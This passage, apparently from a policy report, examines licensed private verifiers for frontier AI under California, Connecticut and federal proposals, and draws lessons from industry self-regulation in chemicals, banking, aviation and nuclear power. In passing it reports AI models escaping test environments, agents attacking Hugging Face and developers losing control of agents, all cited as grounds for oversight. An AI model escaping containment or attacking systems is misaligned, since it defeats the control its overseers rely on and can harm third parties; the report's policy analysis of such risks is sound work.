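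The quality of the supervisor may matter more than who sits on the board. Kahn recounts a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an AI body under the SEC, because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The SEC knows the securities business, so it can tell when FINRA has gone easy on a broker. It has no comparable knowledge of pathogens or of how models escape from test environments, so it could miss a lenient test of either. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, whereas an AI body would do so quickly. Some of the AI body's most important findings would therefore be hidden from the public, and its supervisor would need experts with security clearances to read them. The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body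 for AI, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

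## How far have laws and bills adopted licensed private verifiers?

California and Connecticut have passed laws under which officials will approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. Neither law requires developers to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

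In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote California's Senate Bill 813 to propose a scheme much like Dean Ball's, in which developers choose private oversight in return for legal protection. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were about how long occupational therapists should keep client records. The outside group promoting the bill, known in California as its sponsor, was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow.

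The first SB 813 went much further than Ball's plan, which covered only harm from users' misuse. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software into its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about a danger might make their conduct look intentional.

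Both consumer advocates and business groups opposed the bill. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that courts could already give a company credit for following a good private standard, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standard was bad. A coalition of civil society groups objected to giving private bodies public authority with so little direction from the legislature. It also doubted whether anyone but Fathom could qualify as a certifier. Fathom, which was promoting the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations could qualify, including itself, so the law might have given it customers. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and the trade group TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies.

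The legal protection shrank as the bill advanced.

| Version | Who approves the verifiers? | What is a certificate or audit worth in court? |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Attorney General | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| **After the April 2025 hearing** | Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took due care, which other evidence can overturn |
| **January 2026** | A new state commission | No special value |
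| **Enacted, September 2026** | Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The shield therefore did not survive. The enacted wording gives developers roughly what the Consumer Attorneys said courts would allow anyway.

The final law also dropped the commission. In the June 2026 version, its seven members would have written two levels of standards for AI systems, a legal minimum and a more demanding safety standard. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported that version because the state would set the outcomes and independent experts would check them, which is the division of labour Hadfield and Clark propose. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Both arguments appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and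 Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final law, the state sets criteria for verifiers but no outcomes for AI systems.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with Assembly Bill 1405. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how verifiers apply, what qualifies them and when they lose their status. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee must not depend on the result. Once approved, a verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it need not report its findings about any model.

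AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether companies comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting such audits. They may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous year. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The audit report goes to the company. The agency may investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

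Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. The Assembly committee noted in July that no California law did, although several bills had included such a requirement. Lawmakers had removed it from at least four of them, including SB 53. The committee suspected that the obstacle was a lack of recognised AI auditors with common standards, since industry groups had opposed AB 1405 partly on the grounds that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". On this view, California is creating the profession first so that later laws can rely on it.

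That order makes sense, but it may be slow. Hadfield and Clark expected investors to pay for better oversight because developers would have to buy it. Under SB 813 a verifier has to find developers who volunteer, and without the liability shield it can offer them little except a better reputation and some evidence they could use at trial.

McNerney presented the law as a substitute for federal action, saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, 2026).

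### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut enacted a smaller pilot scheme in May 2026 as part of Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), now Public Act 26-15 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). A Fathom press release attributes the scheme to HB 5222, but the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026) places it in section 33 of SB 5. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and a policy institute will evaluate the programme. The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI (2026).

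Companies take part voluntarily. A summary of the Senate debate on Citizen Portal reports that a company can use its verification as proof of diligence in private lawsuits, but the state's Attorney General can still act against the company. The pilot tests compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, so it may provide little evidence about whether verifiers can judge the risk of a biological weapon. Careful companies are also the most likely to volunteer, so it will be hard to show in the evaluation that verification made any company more careful.

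Virginia has gone only as far as a study. Ohio has a proposal for verifiers in HB 628. TechNet cited that bill as a reason to oppose California's SB 813, because it feared that developers would face different "best practices" in every state.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required "large frontier developers" to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have issued the licences. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue the licences, and it reserves the licensed verifier for a higher tier.

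All three tiers cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The financial tests are based on totals for the previous three years, including affiliates, and a company must meet both.

| Tier | Money tests | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
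| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers some developers that SB 53's revenue test misses, though a laboratory with almost no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers.

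The Under Secretary may raise all these thresholds but not lower them. That fits the sponsors' aim of sparing smaller companies. But if better training methods produce the same dangerous abilities with less computation, the law will cover fewer of the models that have them.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in two other ways. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 only lists topics for them to cover. The bill also counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin cited a model's escape that same week as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

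### When do the benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The licensed verifier must judge whether a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 defines acceptable risk, so the bill's definition is a step towards government setting the required outcome.

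The definition is permissive, though. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion of benefits, and puts the chance that it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 per cent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance were 19 per cent. The developer would not need to add a $5 million safeguard that halved the 1 per cent risk, although it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit test would compare each extra safeguard's benefit with its cost, but this one compares only the model's total expected benefits and harms.

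The definition also leaves open whose benefits count, so a developer's profits might offset a danger to people who will never use the model. The Under Secretary could limit this somewhat through the rules for assessments, and could refuse a licence to a verifier that estimates benefits carelessly. But estimates of both the dangers and the benefits are guesses, and the developer will have the most detailed forecasts of the benefits.

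### From a verifier's report to an emergency order

The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must examine models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. The developer has 14 days to say how it will address any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report.

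A developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or doesn't answer its reports can be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation lasts. But the verification section doesn't require the developer to carry out the corrections. If a verifier says that a lab's security is too weak and the lab replies that it disagrees, the lab seems to have done its duty. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrections by regulation. Publication would also put pressure on the developer, and a bad report would help anyone who later sued.

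The state's power to stop a model depends on "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds a model's safeguards inadequate in a way that poses such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If there is no time for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a provisional order without warning. Provisional orders last up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

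How often this happens may depend on the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk only has to be a material chance of disaster, so under a literal reading, a model that could help terrorists today poses a present risk even if no attack is near. A court might instead use the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would leave a model with serious but less urgent flaws on sale.

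The daily fines are much heavier than California's, and a year-long violation could cost $365 million. They still may not deter a company in a hurry, since a developer that kept its verifier out for the month before a release worth an extra $500 million would owe about $30 million. An emergency order would raise that to $300 million and add the threat of prison, but only the Secretary can issue one, and the bill sets no deadline for answering a referral. These orders are also the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so nobody else in the federal government can step in if the Secretary does nothing.

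### Keeping the verifiers honest

The developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill addresses this mainly through the licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if a model the verifier approved turns out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This resembles the "vigilant pay" in the game by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, and it has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to look for the failures. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check earlier findings, and could perhaps use one verifier to test another's work.

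Verifiers face few other consequences, because the federal bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules cannot be found to have committed it. California, by contrast, removed a liability shield for developers. The federal shield might keep good testers in the market, but it rules out one of the main ways to make private regulators careful.

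The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year how many verifiers had licences, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence from the AI industry. The reports would make it harder for Congress to overlook a captured market. They wouldn't bring verifiers more customers, and Representative Scott Franklin said that the bill covers only a "handful" of companies.

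Another weakness is that the duty to hire a verifier has no fixed start date. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so the duty is very unlikely to begin within the first 18 months. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an administration that disliked the system could leave it unused without breaking the law. The bill also charges developers fees to pay for the federal register but provides no money for supervising verifiers.

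### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California might argue that SB 53 is no longer "new", but the sponsors clearly mean to replace it. SB 813 and AB 1405 would have a better chance of surviving because they regulate verifiers and auditors rather than developers.

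Trahan argues that developers need "a single, clear national standard", and TechNet similarly complains about conflicting state rules. The pre-emption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply at once, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. They might therefore have no enforceable framework duty during that year, which should particularly worry defenders of state law.

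States would keep their general laws, including the kind that California's Attorney General used to sue OpenAI in November. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the federal reports, and could sue developers that break the reporting rules. This is a useful safeguard if the federal government does not act, but the attorneys general could not stop a model, and states could not pass stricter rules if the federal ones proved weak.

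One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and only a first step. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced.

### Which of these are regulatory markets?

| Measure | Must developers use a verifier? | Who chooses and pays? | What does the developer gain? | Who controls the licence? |
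|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 813, March 2025** | No | The developer | A defence against most injury claims | Attorney General |
| **SB 813, enacted** | No | The developer | Evidence for a trial | Government Operations Agency |
| **AB 1405** | No, but auditors must register | The audited company | Nothing beyond the audit report | Government Operations Agency |
| **Connecticut's pilot** | No | The company decides whether to take part | Proof of diligence in private lawsuits | Department of Consumer Protection |
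| **Great American AI Act draft** | Yes, if large | The developer | Compliance with the law | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Yes, if very large | The developer | Compliance with the law | Under Secretary of Commerce |

None of the enacted laws creates a regulatory market in Hadfield's sense, because none requires developers to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The first version of SB 813 proposed voluntary certification with a large reward, and Connecticut's pilot offers a small reward for it. California's enacted SB 813 provides for approved assessors but doesn't require anyone to hire them, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, but the auditor won't need a licence.

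The FRONTIER Act comes closest. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier, several verifiers could compete using their own methods, and the government would set something like a target outcome. The verifier would do more than an auditor, because it would judge whether the developer's rules were good enough as well as whether the developer followed them. But it would have less power than a regulator, because it could not fine the developer or order it to fix anything, and the developer could decline its advice.

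## Do rules written by firms improve safety in other industries?

Rules written by firms have made some industries safer, mostly where an outsider could measure the results and act when they were bad. Braithwaite's figures on stockbrokers showed how many inspections took place, but not whether investors were better off. Later researchers had better data, especially on the American chemical industry, whose plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

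### A code with no penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Because each company's reputation now depended on its rivals' behaviour, the main trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made every member adopt it.

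Members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, none of which set a target for emissions. One practice called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

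King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

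The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, probably because such firms had the most reputation to lose, and they tended to pollute more than similar firms. After 1990 the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the average member cut its emissions only about 2 points faster. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the code might have looked like a success to anyone who saw only that total.

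King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership made firms worse. When they compared each firm with itself over time, members' slower progress relative to similar firms was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not cover accidents. But King and Lenox found no sign that the code sped up members' improvement. The code might have helped non-members improve, if campaigners turned their attention to them.

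Their explanation is that the code protected the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. A careless firm could hide behind its membership because outsiders found it hard to tell members apart. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the underlying problem as free-riding, because the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already pointed to the same weakness in Responsible Care.

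AI developers' safety frameworks were in much the same position before state laws made them partly binding. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports that the chemical association later began requiring members to have outsiders verify their management systems.

### Plans that the law requires

During the early 1990s, fourteen US states passed laws that made factories write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. The laws generally let each factory decide how much to cut. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 in total. Factories that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. An earlier version of the work put the difference in reductions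 at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per factory.

Coglianese and Nash explain how requiring a firm to write a plan can change what it does, even if it doesn't have to carry the plan out. Firms may not look for improvements because looking costs money. Suppose a change in a production process would save a factory $40,000 and reduce its pollution of the local river, but finding the change would take $50,000 of engineers' time. The factory won't look. If the law makes it spend the $50,000 anyway, it will find the change and adopt it, because that saves $40,000 compared with planning and doing nothing.

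The effect lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. This would be expected if the plans mostly uncovered cheap improvements, which a factory eventually runs out of. The result is discouraging for frontier AI. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers dislike unreliable models, but a developer only loses money by delaying a model for a month to repair safeguards against weapons misuse. A duty to plan would reveal the weak safeguards without giving the developer a reason to fix them.

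*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found a smaller effect in the same direction. It followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent. But both studies rely on the plants' own reports. A related paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, shows that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. The reported falls might therefore reflect less honest reporting rather than less pollution.

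Coglianese and Nash brought together several studies of other attempts to improve companies' management and found mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system reported doing better on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms that joined a voluntary federal programme had made big improvements since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. On the Charles River in Boston, water quality improved significantly after the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a public goal for it, and the researchers attributed much of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

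Coglianese and Nash concluded that these methods deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, nevertheless recommend them as the main approach to AI, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to write fixed rules. They cite a fall in food poisoning after American food producers had to write hazard plans, but admit that success is "never guaranteed". They would tighten the requirements for a firm with a bad record, perhaps by requiring it to get its plan approved by a regulator. Frontier developers have no long record, so a regulator would have to choose how strict to be before it knew which firms were careless.

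### Promises made under inspection

From the mid-1990s, the EPA offered lighter penalties to companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel studied factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when those that promised to police themselves complied better.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that factories were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when they and their competitors were heavily inspected, and when they had made the promise without regulators threatening a penalty. Factories with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to follow through. The paper concluded that self-regulation can make use of firms' own sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

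This fits the "benign big guns" of Ayres and Braithwaite, the powerful regulators that rarely threaten anyone. It fits the lower steps of their enforcement pyramid less well, because a firm that promises to reform only after a warning letter may be the least likely to do so. The study can't show whether threats destroy a firm's goodwill or regulators threaten firms that had little goodwill to begin with.

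Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms reported under the EPA's policy with those that the EPA's own inspectors found. The self-reported violations were usually minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have fixed serious violations without reporting them, or failed to find them, and the data can't show which. A regulator that relied on such reports would have thought violations were much less serious than its inspectors found them to be.

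### Banks that measured their own risks

A bank has to hold capital, meaning its shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, once a supervisor had approved the models. This is close to what Braithwaite calls enforced self-regulation.

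The Basel formula gives banks an incentive to underestimate risk. If a bank's model puts a company's chance of defaulting within a year at 1 per cent, a €100 million loan to that company typically needs about €7.4 million of capital. At 0.5 per cent, the loan needs about €5.6 million, and the bank can lend the difference to somebody else.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether banks understated risk when they used their own models. German banks moved their loans to these models in stages, which let the researchers compare loans that had already moved with loans that had not. Loans under the models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, and the understatement was larger at the banks that gained most from it.

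The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they reported to the supervisor. Models can also be wrong by accident, especially around a financial crisis, when more borrowers default than anyone expected, but accidental error would not easily explain the higher rates.

Supervisors had approved these models, but approval did not prevent the problem. A supervisor has to judge thousands of parameters against defaults that haven't happened yet. The European Central Bank later reviewed banks' models in detail, which took 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. By the time it finished in 2021, it had found more than 5,800 shortcomings, and the corrections raised the banks' measured risk by about 12 per cent. Governments have also agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital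 requirement below the standard calculation.

Bank supervisors could at least count defaults. An AI regulator that approved a developer's own method of estimating the risk of a biological attack would have no such figures, so it would take much longer to notice a biased method, if it noticed at all.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers employed by aircraft makers certify parts of a design on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which it chose these engineers and managed their work. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. In Braithwaite's terms, Boeing had a compliance unit and the FAA audited it.

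Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA engineers certifying the aircraft did not. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

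The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes how the internal safeguard failed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system went wrong, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about the test, and none told the FAA. Among engineers in this role who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

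A criminal penalty for silence, which Braithwaite wanted for compliance directors, might have helped here, but only if the engineers had understood how much the test mattered. It would not have helped with the FAA's response to the first crash. The agency's own analysts estimated that the design, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

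The evidence on Boeing comes from a series of accident investigations with no comparison group, and flying became very safe during the decades in which delegation was already in place. The case is therefore better evidence about the conditions in which delegation fails than about whether it makes flying less safe overall. Boeing was hurrying to match a new aircraft from Airbus and wanted to avoid any change that would require airlines to retrain pilots in a simulator. The FAA had too few people who understood the system well enough to know which questions to ask.

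In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the company engineers who act on its behalf and made it illegal for companies to interfere with them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 thought the company's new arrangements were better but still left room for managers to retaliate, for instance through pay. Braithwaite had worried about similar pressure through refused travel requests.

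### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reads them out to the assembled chief executives once a year, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums.

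Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of it. Shutdown figures are consistent with his view. The average American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times in 1980, and by the 2000s many went a whole year without doing so. But INPO's contribution is hard to isolate, because there are no non-member operators to compare with and the public regulator tightened its own rules over the same years.

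INPO and Responsible Care both relied on peer pressure, but King and Lenox list several differences between them. Nuclear power had fewer companies, and they hardly competed because government set most electricity prices. Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

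The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and shut it down. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The arrangement has still missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC had caught the damage, and the NRC had agreed to let the plant run for several more weeks before a safety inspection. A regulator that knows an industry is policing itself fairly well may check it less closely.

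### Europe's code on disinformation

The closest European precedent for the AI Code of Practice is the code on disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version in October 2018, together with advertising groups. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The companies reported on their own progress, and no law required them to follow the code. The Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that the companies applied it unevenly and that there were no agreed measures of success. The European Court of Auditors said in 2021 that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable.

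A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments, and the EU's Digital Services Act was expected to give it legal backing soon. Each company could choose which commitments to accept. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023, a few months before its duties under the act began. The Commission couldn't stop Twitter from leaving, but the act would still apply to it. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

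In February 2025 the European Commission and national regulators recognised the Code of Practice on Disinformation as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective that July. Independent auditors now check every year whether signatories keep their commitments. Before the change, some signatories withdrew from commitments they had accepted in 2022. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube.

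It is hard to say whether the code reduced disinformation, because nobody has measured how much there would have been without it. Companies promised a great deal when the code had no legal force, and less as it gained legal force and auditors were going to check. The smaller set of promises may still be more valuable. Signatories to the AI Code have less room to pick individual commitments because they sign whole chapters, though a company can leave out the chapters it dislikes, as xAI did.

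### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

| Case | Who could punish a firm? | Could outsiders measure results? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care, 1990–96** | The trade association, which never did | Yes, from emissions reports | Members improved no faster than other firms |
| **State planning laws** | The state, for having no plan | Yes, from emissions reports | Releases fell for about six years |
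| **Promises to the EPA** | The EPA | Partly | Factories kept promises more often where inspection was heavy |
| **German banks' models** | The bank supervisor | Yes, but years later | Banks understated their risks |
| **Boeing** | The FAA | Hardly, before the crashes | Engineers did not report a known danger |
| **INPO** | The NRC | Yes, from shutdowns and other events | Fewer shutdowns, with some serious failures |
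| **EU disinformation code** | Nobody, until the new law | Barely | Companies promised less as the code became binding |

Several of the failures happened even though a public body had the power to punish, so that power is not enough. The FAA and the bank supervisors had ample powers but did not know enough to use them in time. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King looks back on this research and writes that effective programmes have in common that somebody outside the industry can discipline the members and somebody impartial checks them.

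Inspection is the condition that governments could most easily meet for frontier AI, because it depends mainly on money and legal access. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant. No AI regulator has staff permanently inside a developer, although the EU's planned workshop on embedded evaluation suggests that its AI Office is considering it. Placing two inspectors at each of the dozen or so important developers would take about 24 people. Recruiting people who understand the models, and keeping the companies from hiring them away, would probably be harder than paying them.

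Results are harder to measure, because nobody can compare developers by their number of catastrophes. Nuclear regulators handled the same problem by counting smaller events that come before an accident, such as automatic shutdowns. The equivalent for AI might be how often a model escapes its test environment, or how often outside testers break its safeguards. California's lawsuit cites the number of times OpenAI has lost control of its agents. That number means little until other developers have to count in the same way and someone can check the counts, because otherwise the most honest developer will look the most dangerous.

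Frontier AI only partly resembles nuclear power on the third condition, a shared interest in preventing a rival's accident. There are few developers, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules on them all. But nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so an operator that shut down for repairs lost no customers to its neighbour. An AI developer that delays a model might lose its lead. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but that alone did not make them cleaner. If developers are to police one another as nuclear operators do, it would help if delaying a model for safety put them at as little competitive disadvantage as a shutdown put a power plant. So far only a government could arrange that, by holding all developers to the same delay.

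## Are private inspectors reliable when the inspected firm pays?

Private inspectors often go easy on the firms that choose and pay them. In the best experiment on this, they became much more honest when someone other than the firm chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. AI developers would also choose their own overseers under both the FRONTIER Act and Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. Unlike Boeing's certifying engineers, who were its employees, the inspectors in the cases below worked for separate organisations, and most held a licence they could lose.

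### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

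In 2009 and 2010 four economists tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

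- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

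The plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the samples. The auditors reported that only 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible without getting the client into trouble.

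The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, for all pollutants together, near the end of the second year.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **According to the auditors** | 85% | 67% |
| **According to the engineers** | 56% | 62% |
| **Gap** | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. This was not because it attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them.

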